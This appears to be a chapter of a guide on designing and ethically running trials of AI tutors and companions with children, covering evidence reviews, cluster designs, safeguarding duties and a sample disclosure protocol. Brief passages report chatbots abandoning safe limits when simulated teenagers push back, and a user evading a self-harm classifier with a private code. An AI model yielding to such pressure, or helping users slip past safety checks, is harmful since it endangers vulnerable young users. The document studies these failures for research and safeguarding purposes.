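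### Tutor trials in schools

Researchers have run many such experiments on AI tutors, but few provide strong evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026), a Stanford University review from the AI Hub for Education, identifies 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect, from a collection of 1,686. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 were randomised trials or compared groups in some other systematic way, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and only five tested tools for pupils in American schools.

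Pooling many studies doesn't solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All of them reached positive conclusions, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Single trials have had more mixed results.

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on about 50 maths classes in grades 9 to 11, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the procedure. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and they then took an exam without help. Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had their notes and textbooks, and others had "GPT Base",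 a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which held the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook classes, and those with GPT Tutor 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the textbook classes, though the true loss could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented this loss, but its pupils did only about as well as the textbook classes.

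This seems to be because pupils copied GPT Base's answers without reading the reasoning. In the chat logs, they mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. GPT Base was right only about half the time, yet pupils did not repeat its faulty reasoning in the exam, as they probably would have if they had studied it. Chatbots now make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so copying earns better practice marks and may tempt pupils more.

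Pupils with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A survey asking these pupils whether AI helped them learn would therefore have given misleading results.

The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured what pupils learned from one practice period, not what they knew by summer. The textbook classes had no laptops, so the comparison includes any effect of the laptops. At this school, 77% of the pupils in the main analysis had two parents with degrees, so the result may not hold for pupils whose parents have less education.

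*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a 2026 English trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, with pupils in Years 9 and 10. For four weeks, half the pupils did a 30-minute Medly activity each week, while the others spent the same time revising with any resources they liked except Medly. On a test of the topic, pupils assigned to Medly averaged about 14 marks out of 35, and the rest averaged about 11.4. The difference is a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread.

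After an internal ethics review and an independent academic one, headteachers gave consent and parents did not have to sign anything. The paper cites research showing that opt-in permission can skew a sample. Relying on headteachers' consent is easy to defend for a study that compared two ways of revising material pupils had already been taught. It would be much harder to defend a headteacher agreeing on parents' behalf to a study that gives a child an AI companion.

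Even though the trial skipped the signatures, 285 of the 929 pupils who took the first test (31%) did not take the last one. Losses were higher in the comparison group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%). This difference can't explain the result by itself. If the comparison group had kept as many pupils as the Medly group, and every extra pupil had scored full marks, its average would have risen only to about 13.2. But the trial can't rule out that different kinds of pupil left each group. Class teachers also approved the marks, which an AI system had proposed, and many probably knew who had used Medly. The Turkish team avoided this problem by hiring outside graders.

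Pupils in the Medly group scored about 0.18 marks higher for each extra question they answered. Harrison and colleagues rightly do not treat this as an effect of Medly, because keener pupils probably answered more questions and would have done better anyway. Their main result comes from an **intention-to-treat** analysis, which compares all pupils by the group they were assigned to, including those who hardly opened Medly. Excluding those pupils would undo the random assignment, because nobody can identify the pupils in the other group who would have used it just as little.

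Google has helped to run two other school trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) compared human tutors working alone with Google's tutoring model, whose messages were checked by human tutors. Among 165 British pupils, those helped by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, while those helped only by human tutors solved 60.7%. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils gained about a quarter of a standard deviation in maths when teachers used Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. Stronger pupils gained more. When New York's mayor explained his moratorium, he discounted research of this kind because a company that could profit had paid for it.

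The largest American trial had less encouraging results. According to a summary by Walker and colleagues, Oreopoulos and colleagues assigned 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 to practise maths online with or without an AI tutor. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, finished fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test.

These trials tested different tutors against different alternatives, so their results don't contradict one another. They also tested particular versions of products that keep changing. Harrison and colleagues call an AI tutor a "moving intervention" because a company may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the results. They propose small trials that schools repeat with each new version, which seems sensible as long as disappointing results are published too.

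### Companion experiments with young people

Children have had to do much less in experiments on companions. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of a warm chatbot with a plainer one, the young people only read transcripts of about 175 words each. Parents gave consent online and forwarded a link to their child, who gave assent.

This design was efficient because each young person read both versions and served as their own comparison, and safe because nobody had time to become attached. But the finding that anxious young people liked the warm version better is observational, since researchers can't assign anxiety. The headline figure of 67% preferring the warm version leaves out 27 young people who wanted to talk to neither chatbot and four who weren't sure. Counting them, the figure is 60%.

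*Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) tested a practice tool for handling arguments in group chats. In the study, 28 Hebrew-speaking children aged 9 to 11 joined a chat in which one AI character refused to invite another to his "boys only" birthday party. A third, Lilo, coached the child with a red, yellow or green light. After one session, the children felt better able to cope with unpleasant messages.

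Every child used Lilo, so the study had no comparison group. Some of the gain may have come from practising an argument of any kind, or from guessing what the adults hoped to hear. Lilo's characters are used only for one rehearsed quarrel, so it is not a companion in the usual sense. But the study shows that researchers can design a situation in which 9-year-olds talk to invented characters under supervision.

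Longer trials have used adults. In one by Chan and colleagues, described by Walker and colleagues, 134 university students either discussed personal dilemmas every day for two weeks with one of three kinds of AI companion or wrote in a journal without AI. All three companion groups became more confident in social situations. In another, Cachia and colleagues studied 486 American undergraduates, some of whom used Flourish, an AI well-being app, for six weeks. Students with the app became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging than those who had only the usual support, but the app had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

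None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review assigned anyone under 18 to a companion for friendship or emotional support. The review covers education and draws mostly on preprints, so it could have missed trials by psychologists or clinicians. Its two trials with students don't settle the question for 13-year-olds, because a 20-year-old student who volunteers for a well-being app has chosen to look after her mood. Flourish's makers designed it for that purpose, while commercial companions also have to keep users returning.

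### When assignment is fair

Researchers who randomly assign children to an AI companion or tutor need to be uncertain whether it will help or harm them, a condition ethicists call **equipoise**. The risk must also stay within what the rules allow for children, and neither group should be treated worse than it would have been outside the study.

Whether experts are uncertain depends on the product and the child. They are clearly uncertain about tutors, because trials have produced conflicting results. They could also disagree in good faith about a supervised well-being companion for 16-year-olds, because a similar app made undergraduates less lonely, while warm chatbots appeal most to anxious teenagers. But few experts would expect a lonely 13-year-old to benefit from an unrestricted companion that will role-play a romance, so a trial would mainly measure how much it harmed her.

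Uncertainty about which group is better off can also end partway through a trial. If the companion group is clearly lonelier after six weeks of a planned 12, the team can no longer use that uncertainty to justify continuing. Before the trial starts, the team should decide what difference would make it stop and arrange for someone outside the team to check the figures. Stopping for one distressed child needs separate rules.

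Even a trial of a tutor can easily treat groups unfairly. In the Turkish trial, marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' final grades. The textbook classes averaged 28% in practice and the GPT Tutor classes about 64%. Unless the school adjusted for this, pupils in the textbook classes got lower grades because of their random assignment. A school could avoid the problem by grading each group separately or by leaving practice marks out of final grades.

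What a companion trial can show also depends on the comparison. Almost any friendly attention may cheer up a lonely child, so a companion will probably look good compared with nothing. The journal Chan and colleagues used as a comparison was a better test because it also took up students' time. Parents and schools would learn more from a comparison with something they might offer, such as a weekly lunch club, although the club would be much harder to run.

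Many teenagers already use companions, which weakens any comparison. In Kim and colleagues' online sample, 58% of the young people had used a companion app. Suppose 80% of the pupils assigned to a companion use it, and 30% of the others use one of their own. The groups then differ in use by only 50 percentage points, so the measured effect will be about half the true one. Detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many pupils. The team could exclude existing users, but it would learn nothing about them.

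### Safer designs

Researchers can instead **assign less use**. They recruit teenagers who already use a companion every day and randomly ask half of them to take a four-week break or stay under 15 minutes a day. The others carry on as before, and the team can offer them the same break afterwards. This design doesn't expose anyone to a new product, but it might still cause some distress, because a teenager who relies on a companion at night may miss it badly.

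This design measures the effect of cutting down, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. A year of confiding in an app could weaken friendships that a month without it doesn't repair. Teenagers who can't imagine a month without their companion will probably refuse to join. Those who do join know what they are giving up and may expect to feel better. Dana would still need her father's signature, so users like her would be missing again.

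**Changing one feature** lets everyone keep the companion. A team might remove late-night notifications for half of the users, or have the companion mention once a day that it has no feelings. Removing a feature that seems harmful is easier to justify than adding one. Some researchers already test tutors this way. In a Taiwanese trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, 770 high school students used the same AI tutor for five months, and only the order of the exercises differed. Students whose exercises adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher when they worked without help.

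A team can test two features at once without recruiting extra users. With 400 users, it could change the notifications for 100, add the reminder for 100, do both for 100 and do neither for 100. To measure the effect of the notifications, it compares the 200 users whose notifications changed with the 200 whose didn't. It then uses all 400 again to test the reminder. Oreopoulos and colleagues used this design to test an AI tutor and a rule that pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The tutor improved pupils' answers on one practised question, but only when the rule was in place.

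But feature tests can't show whether children would be better off with no companion at all. They also need either a chatbot built for research or a company's help, and a company may agree to test its notifications but refuse to test the features that keep users talking.

**A waiting list** lets every child use the product, but some start later. In *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood*, Wang and Liu (2026) used one in a trial of learning apps, which had no conversational AI, with 250 Chinese children aged 4 to 6. Half of the classes used the apps for 12 weeks and did better than the others on a test of the thinking skills behind coding. The other classes then used the apps for four weeks.

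Giving the second group access later is a fair way to share something that probably helps. It is much less suitable for companions, because it eventually exposes every child and leaves no unexposed group for a long-term comparison. The delay does let the team cancel the second group's turn if the first group does badly.

Researchers can study **changes that would happen anyway** without assigning children themselves. In a hypothetical example, average writing scores rise from 60 to 62 in a district that blocks AI, and from 61 to 65 in a neighbouring district that doesn't. The estimated effect of the block is a loss of two points, provided scores in both districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate is more convincing if several districts introduce a block at different times, because something else would have to change in each district at the same time as its block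 to produce the same pattern.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, used the release of ChatGPT in this way. FutureEd describes the paper, and Walker and colleagues give the design. The team analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths programme, for American students from grade 5 to college. Word problems are easier to enter into a chatbot than problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on word problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 70% success rate to about 64%.

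Records like these include pupils whose parents would never have returned a consent form. But ALEKS records don't show which pupils used ChatGPT. No comparable records exist for loneliness, so researchers who want to use the next policy change to study it have to survey pupils beforehand, and schools and companies often give little warning.

A company could easily run a randomized experiment by introducing a new protection in stages. When OpenAI introduced its stricter teen version of ChatGPT, for example, it could have moved randomly chosen accounts first and surveyed both groups before moving the rest. Every teenager would have got the protection eventually.

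### What a class is worth

In schools, assigning whole classes is often easier than assigning individual pupils. If half a class has an AI tutor, the other half will probably look at their classmates' screens. To prevent this, Medly blocked the relevant lessons for the comparison pupils, but pupils can share logins.

Assigning classes costs precision, because pupils in the same class are alike. They share a teacher and a timetable, and often friends. The **intraclass correlation** measures this as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between classes. At 0, classmates are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 everyone in a class has the same score. The **design effect** uses it to show how much information the clustering wastes:

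design effect = 1 + (pupils per class − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so the class provides about as much information as 25 / 4.6 = 5.4 pupils with independent results. If only 12 of the 25 take part, the design effect falls to 1 + 11 × 0.15 = 2.65, and the class provides about as much information as 12 / 2.65 = 4.5 such pupils, or about a sixth less.

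The table also includes a lower correlation, which may be more realistic for loneliness than for exam marks. The last column gives the number of classes each group needs to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If pupils' results were independent of their classmates' results, this would take about 175 pupils per group.

| Intraclass correlation | Pupils taking part per class | One class is worth | Classes needed per group |
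|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 25 | 5.4 pupils | 33 |
| 0.15 | 12 | 4.5 pupils | 39 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 11.4 pupils | 16 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 7.7 pupils | 23 |

At the lower correlation, losing 13 pupils per class removes about a third of the information, but a team can make up for that by recruiting seven more classes per group. Wang and Liu had only ten classes in all. With a correlation of 0.07, their 250 children provided about as much information as 93 independently sampled children. Wang and Liu calculated that the trial had only a 49% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They argue that the design was sufficient because it found an effect. This overrates the design, because a small trial tends to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

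Adding more classes to a trial does not correct the bias that arises when lonely pupils are less likely to join. In a class of 25, for example, a companion might make five lonely pupils lonelier by half a standard deviation and leave the others unaffected. The average effect on the class would be 0.10 standard deviations. If only 12 pupils joined and one of them was lonely, the average effect among those 12 would be about 0.04. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but if pupils joined in the same pattern, the expected result would still be about 0.04 in a trial with 400 classes.

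The comparison becomes unfair if families learn their class's assignment before they decide whether to join. Parents may refuse more often if their child's class will get a companion than if it will carry on as usual, and the groups will then differ from the first day. Wang and Liu asked parents and children for consent before assigning the classes. Of the 268 children they approached, 260 joined, so both groups were nearly complete at the start. A companion trial could not expect so many to agree, but it could also ask before assigning classes.

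## What do researchers owe a child who discloses harm or grows attached?

A trial of an AI companion works only if children talk to it, and some of them will type things they have told nobody else. Suppose that in the third week of Ruth's hypothetical study, Idris writes to Bean, "my uncle hurts me and I'm not allowed to tell". Ruth told him that she and Sam would read his chats, but after two weeks of talking to a cartoon on his own, an 8-year-old has probably stopped thinking about them. Sam reads the message the next morning. He has to act on it, which means revealing something that Idris thought he was telling only Bean.

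Few people would say Sam should keep quiet. It is harder to decide what to do about vaguer messages and how to avoid making Idris feel tricked.

### What the law requires

**Safeguarding** is the duty to protect a child at risk of harm, along with the procedures for doing so. The legal requirements depend on the place and often on the researcher's job. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023) describes how US state laws designate the professions that must report suspected abuse or neglect. Other places put the duty on every adult, according to the ethics toolkit of Digital Child, an Australian research centre. A psychologist could therefore have a legal duty to report that a computer scientist reading the same chat does not. The toolkit tells researchers to report suspected abuse even when the law doesn't require it, which is the better rule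 because a child's safety shouldn't depend on the profession of the researcher who reads the chat.

In February 2026, England had no general legal duty to report child abuse (Family Law, *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward*, 2026). A new law has since created one for sexual abuse only. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it applies to people in "regulated activity" with children, such as teachers, healthcare staff and sports coaches. If a child or a perpetrator tells them about sexual abuse, or they witness it, they must tell the police or the local authority as soon as reasonably practicable. They can wait up to seven days if reporting sooner would put a child's life at risk. Failing to report is not a crime, but it can lead to a ban on working with children. Anyone who obstructs a report could go to prison for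 up to seven years.

The duty should come into force in May 2027, according to *Updates to reporting sexual abuse and DBS checks* (2026) from the CPSU, a British child protection unit for sport. The rules would therefore change during a study that follows children from January to the summer of that year.

It isn't clear how the duty will apply to a researcher who only reads chats. A lawyer could argue that a child who types a disclosure to Bean has told a program, not Sam. The government still has to publish detailed guidance, as the children's charity NSPCC points out in *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026). Sam shouldn't wait for that guidance or try to work out from one sentence whether "hurts me" means sexual abuse, which is for children's services to find out.

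These laws mainly concern what other people do to a child, so they give researchers little guidance when a 13-year-old writes about hurting herself. Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues (2001), in *Adolescent preventive health research at a crossroads*, faced this problem in a study of alcohol and HIV prevention that asked teenagers about suicidal thoughts. They describe general agreement that abuse justifies breaking confidentiality, but much less agreement about suicidal thoughts, unprotected sex, or drinking and driving. With an anonymous survey, they would not have had to decide whether to break confidentiality, but it is hard to follow teenagers over time without knowing who they are.

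### What a team can promise

Mills and colleagues found a workable compromise between anonymity and real names by having children choose fruit and vegetable pseudonyms that could be traced back to them. The researchers kept a register on encrypted devices or, in schools with opt-out permission, the class teacher kept a list. When one child produced a story that might have alluded to sexual violence, the team knew only the pseudonym. They told the school's safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection, who identified the child, investigated and reported back. The children already knew from the assent mat that this could happen.

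A companion study can copy this arrangement, but a child may write something frightening in the evening, when staff can't get to a register kept in a classroom cupboard. Someone on duty must be able to open the register whenever children can use the chatbot.

*Dating and sexual violence research in the schools* describes a team that relied on the usual procedures of giving every pupil a list of places to get help after a survey and removing identifying details from the answers. The first results included disclosures of violence, and the researchers became concerned that the list was not enough.

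American researchers with a **Certificate of Confidentiality** can also legally refuse a subpoena for information that might identify a participant. NIH's policy notice on the certificates, *NOT-OD-17-109*, requires universities to have internal controls to make sure their staff comply.

A certificate would not stop an American team from reporting a message like Idris's. Researchers can still disclose what the law requires, though not in court or similar proceedings, according to guidance from UTHealth, a university in Texas. The consent wording in Brandeis University's *Certificates of Confidentiality* gives child abuse as an example of a legally required disclosure, and also allows any disclosure the participant has consented to. Researchers will usually need that consent to tell a parent about self-harm. A form that mentions only abuse could leave a team unsure whether it may ring the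 mother of a suicidal 14-year-old. Teachers College's *Suggested consent form language describing CoC protections* has a blank space where researchers list everything they will report, including harm to self or others.

The certificate protects information that researchers collect for the study, but probably not the copy that a chatbot company keeps for its own business.

### Live, daily or afterwards

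How quickly a team can respond depends on when someone reads the chats. Suppose all 60 children in Ruth's study talk to Bean for 15 minutes a day for four weeks, and Bean is available only from 4 to 7 pm.

| When the team reads | Work involved | What the team takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Five chats at once on average, and more at busy times | Stepping in within minutes, and an adult presence that every child knows about |
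| Daily | 60 chats a day, or five hours at five minutes each, including weekends | Acting by the next day |
| After the study | 1,680 chats, or 140 hours | Acting on messages that may be a month old, with no protection in the meantime |

Elbaum and colleagues watched live as children used Lilo, the practice tool for arguments in group chats. Each child shared a phone screen with one experimenter over Zoom. A parent helped with the setup, then left the room but stayed nearby. The experimenters planned to end any chat still going after about 20 minutes. Chats lasted 17.8 minutes on average, but the longest lasted 31.4, so a chat can run past a time limit that relies on an adult interrupting the child, even when the adult is watching.

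Live observation suits one session with 28 children. It would be expensive for Ruth and would change what she is studying, because a companion that an adult is always watching is not much like the one in Dana's bedroom. Reading chats only at the end of the study is hard to justify when the team has supplied the companion. Donated chats can only be read after children have written them, but the team should read each file within days of receiving it.

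### Automatic flags

A team can also use software that flags worrying messages as children write them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested such flags on real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the study was not about children.

Ash has a separate safety classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk and self-harm. The team had a language model check 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, and it flagged 800. The classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed about 15% of the real cases in this group.

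The language model did better in a random sample of 600 conversations. It flagged all six real cases that clinicians found, along with five false alarms. But with only six cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports on a different filter and a prepared set of examples. The filter missed 8 of about 131 examples of self-harm and raised 6 false alarms. For suicide, it missed 4 of about 123 and raised 17 false alarms. The false alarms look few because roughly one example in seven concerned self-harm, far more than a study of ordinary children would produce. If one message in 100 concerned self-harm, the same error rates would give about 94 correct alarms and 79 false ones in every 10,000 messages. At one in 1,000, there would be 9 correct alarms and 80 false ones.

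If the language model's results for Ash held for Bean, Ruth's 1,680 chats would set off about 31 alarms, roughly one a day, and 14 would be false. She could cope with that. Missed cases are the bigger worry. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to it, and the classifier raised no alarm when the user later wrote only in code. Teenagers who want to hide something from adults could easily do the same. A person therefore still has to read the chats each day, and the flags help them read the most urgent ones first.

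The chatbot's own replies are a further safeguard, but a weaker one than they seem. Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, but general chatbots may be less dependable. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from Vals AI and Stanford University, tested 18 of them in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Without instructions for dealing with teenagers, most of the chatbots failed to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often when the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, with failures rising by 10 to 12 percentage points. This matters in a four-week study because a lonely child will have many chances to push back.

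### Whether children hold back when they know

Telling children that an adult will read their chats may change what they write. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey of 12- to 17-year-olds in which 1% reported suicidal thoughts when told that researchers would share information with parents, compared with 8% when promised confidentiality.

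In a school of 1,000 pupils, that is the difference between 10 and 80. If the pupils were equally troubled under both promises, the stricter rule would leave 70 of them out of the data and without help. Under full confidentiality the researchers would find them, but could do little except give them a helpline number. A promise in between might work better than either, such as telling children that a counsellor will talk to them first and that the two of them will then decide how to tell a parent. Nobody knows what percentage of pupils would disclose under that promise.

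The survey doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues report it second-hand and do not explain whether the two groups were otherwise alike. The pupils surveyed were also told that researchers would tell their parents, which is much more alarming than being told that a researcher will read their words. The children who tried Lilo felt safe experimenting even though an adult could see their screens, but they were rehearsing someone else's quarrel and had no secrets at stake. *Adolescents’ Experiences of Participating in Sensitive Research* reports that some young people were reluctant to disclose abuse because they feared that researchers would pass it on, but that a full explanation of the procedures and a trusted researcher made disclosure easier.

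A team could test this directly by randomly telling half the children that a person reads every chat, and the other half that software checks every chat and a person reads only those it flags. What each group is told would have to be true, so the second group would have less protection and should use a milder chatbot. To detect a difference as large as 8% versus 1%, the team would need about 140 children in each group.

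Researchers shouldn't read children's chats in secret, even if secrecy would make the children more candid. A child who found out would have good reason not to confide in an adult again.

Parents' access is a separate decision from the researchers' access. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), experts thought parents should be alerted to explicit self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but not to ordinary sadness or loneliness. One expert doubted that any young person would willingly use a platform that logged everything for parents. Parents wanted to know more than the experts thought necessary, and asked for alerts with context and advice on how to respond. These are opinions, and no experiment with children has compared such policies. The experts' threshold is still sensible for a study, except when a child's distress comes from home. Telling those parents can increase the danger,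 as Ruiz-Canela and colleagues note.

### When a child grows attached

Some children are likely to grow attached. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli's 2026 synthesis of expert views, cites a British survey in which 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds said that chatting with an AI was like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition, the figure was 50%. Neugnot-Cerioli treats time limits, reminders that the AI is not a person, and the handling of crises as connected controls that keep a chatbot in the role of a tool. Researchers who provide the chatbot can set all of these controls.

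A rule that stops the study only when a child is distressed will miss the children who are most attached. Idris may be delighted with Bean and want more of it. The team has to watch for signs such as asking for extra time day after day, staying up late or turning down friends. Researchers have no tested thresholds for these signs, so they should agree on some with a clinician before the first child starts and publish them with the results.

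A child whose access to Bean ends early should still answer the remaining questionnaires and stay in the analysis, like any child who stops. Leaving these children out would make it look as if hardly anyone became attached.

The ending also needs a plan. The chats with Bean could stop abruptly on day 28, or Ruth could reduce them over the last ten days, from daily to every other day and then to one final session. A gradual ending gives Idris time to adjust and Ruth time to notice if he is struggling. But it prolongs his contact with Bean, and rationing the chats may make Bean more appealing. With no trial to settle the question, a short taper is the more cautious choice, because an abrupt ending would leave Ruth to discover any problem after the chats had stopped.

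Bean should say goodbye in fixed wording, as it does when a child wants to stop, and it should never tell Idris that it will miss him. Ruth should also plan for children who want to keep talking to Bean. If Bean is a commercial product, the study will have introduced Idris to it, and he could ask his mother for it the next day. She needs to know this before she gives permission.

If a child was silent for 60 seconds, Lilo's characters began talking to each other, mainly to draw the child back in. This may be harmless in one session with an experimenter watching, but in a study at home it would work against a child who had gone quiet because he wanted to stop.

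### Explaining the machine, and undoing a deception

A child who has known from the start that Bean is a program still needs a conversation at the end of the study. Ruth could let Idris type one of his favourite messages into a fresh copy of Bean that has no record of his earlier chats. He would see that its replies are just as friendly, which would explain Bean's warmth better than a sentence about algorithms. She should do this gently, and skip it if he is upset.

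Elbaum and colleagues told participants that the characters were AI, but they made one of them, Sagi, deliberately confrontational. At the end of the interview, the experimenter explained this and said that the team did not endorse his behaviour. Otherwise, a 9-year-old might have concluded that adults thought it was fine to keep a girl away from a birthday party.

Some designs also mislead the child about who is speaking. A researcher may secretly type the chatbot's replies to test an idea before anyone builds it. This compromises the child's privacy, because she thinks she is confiding in a machine when an adult is reading and answering. Other designs lead a child to believe that an AI is a friend her own age, and she loses that friend when the deception ends.

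Either deception might be acceptable in a ten-minute game about favourite animals, if the researcher explains it the same day, checks that the child has understood and lets her withdraw what she wrote. Her earlier assent counts for little because she gave it under a false belief, so the researcher should ask again before using her words. Researchers should use neither deception in a companion study lasting weeks, because the child will disclose too much and become too attached for a later explanation to put things right.

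### A protocol for a companion study

This invented protocol is for Ruth's study in England. Families receive a copy before they agree, and Ruth explains the parts that concern Idris in words he can follow. The time limits are based on judgement rather than research findings.

Ruth leads the study and is the person children know. Sam reads every chat by noon the next day. Priya, a clinical psychologist, is on call whenever Bean is available and receives the automatic flags. Helen, the university's safeguarding lead, makes reports to the authorities. Ruth, Priya and Helen can open the register that links pseudonyms to names. If one of them is away, a named deputy takes over. If nobody can cover for Priya, Bean stays off that day.

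Bean is available from 4 to 7 pm, for 15 minutes per child. The app gives a two-minute warning and then a fixed closing message from the team.

| Trigger | Who acts, and how | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A child seems to be in immediate danger | Whoever sees it calls 999. Priya then rings a parent, unless the parent may be the danger | At once |
| A child discloses abuse by anyone | Sam tells Helen, who reports it to children's services or the police. Nobody on the team questions the child or confronts the family | Within an hour of reading, with the report made the same day |
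| A child writes about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, without immediate danger | Priya talks to the child, then tells a parent with the child's knowledge. If home is the cause, she consults Helen first | Same evening for a flag, same day if Sam finds it |
| A flagged message is unclear, such as "I don't want to be here any more" | Priya reads the whole chat and treats it as serious if she can't rule that out | 30 minutes |
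| A child is sad, lonely or has fallen out with a friend | Ruth asks how things are going, without quoting the chat. No report to parents | Next weekly call |
| A child asks for extra time on three days in a week, loses sleep over Bean or turns down friends for it | Ruth pauses Bean and speaks to the child and a parent. Priya decides whether Bean comes back | Within 24 hours |
| Bean gives a harmful reply | Sam or Priya switches Bean off for everyone. Ruth tells the families and the ethics committee | Off at once, families told within 24 hours |
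| A child wants to stop | The app locks Bean. Ruth rings to say goodbye and does not try to change the child's mind | Locked at once, call by the next day |

Ruth tells every child on the first day when the chats will end and reminds them each week. The chats taper from day 19. After the final session, she explains the study again, answers questions and tells each child which adults they can talk to now that the chats with Bean are over. She rings after two weeks and again after two months to ask the child and a parent separately how things are. Priya sees any child who is still upset.

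In the case at the start, Sam reads Idris's message at half past nine and tells Helen before half past ten. Helen rings children's services, who advise her on what to say to Idris's mother and when. Ruth does not ask Idris what happened. Once children's services agree, she visits him, reminds him that she promised to tell a grown-up if she was worried, and tells him he did nothing wrong by writing the message.
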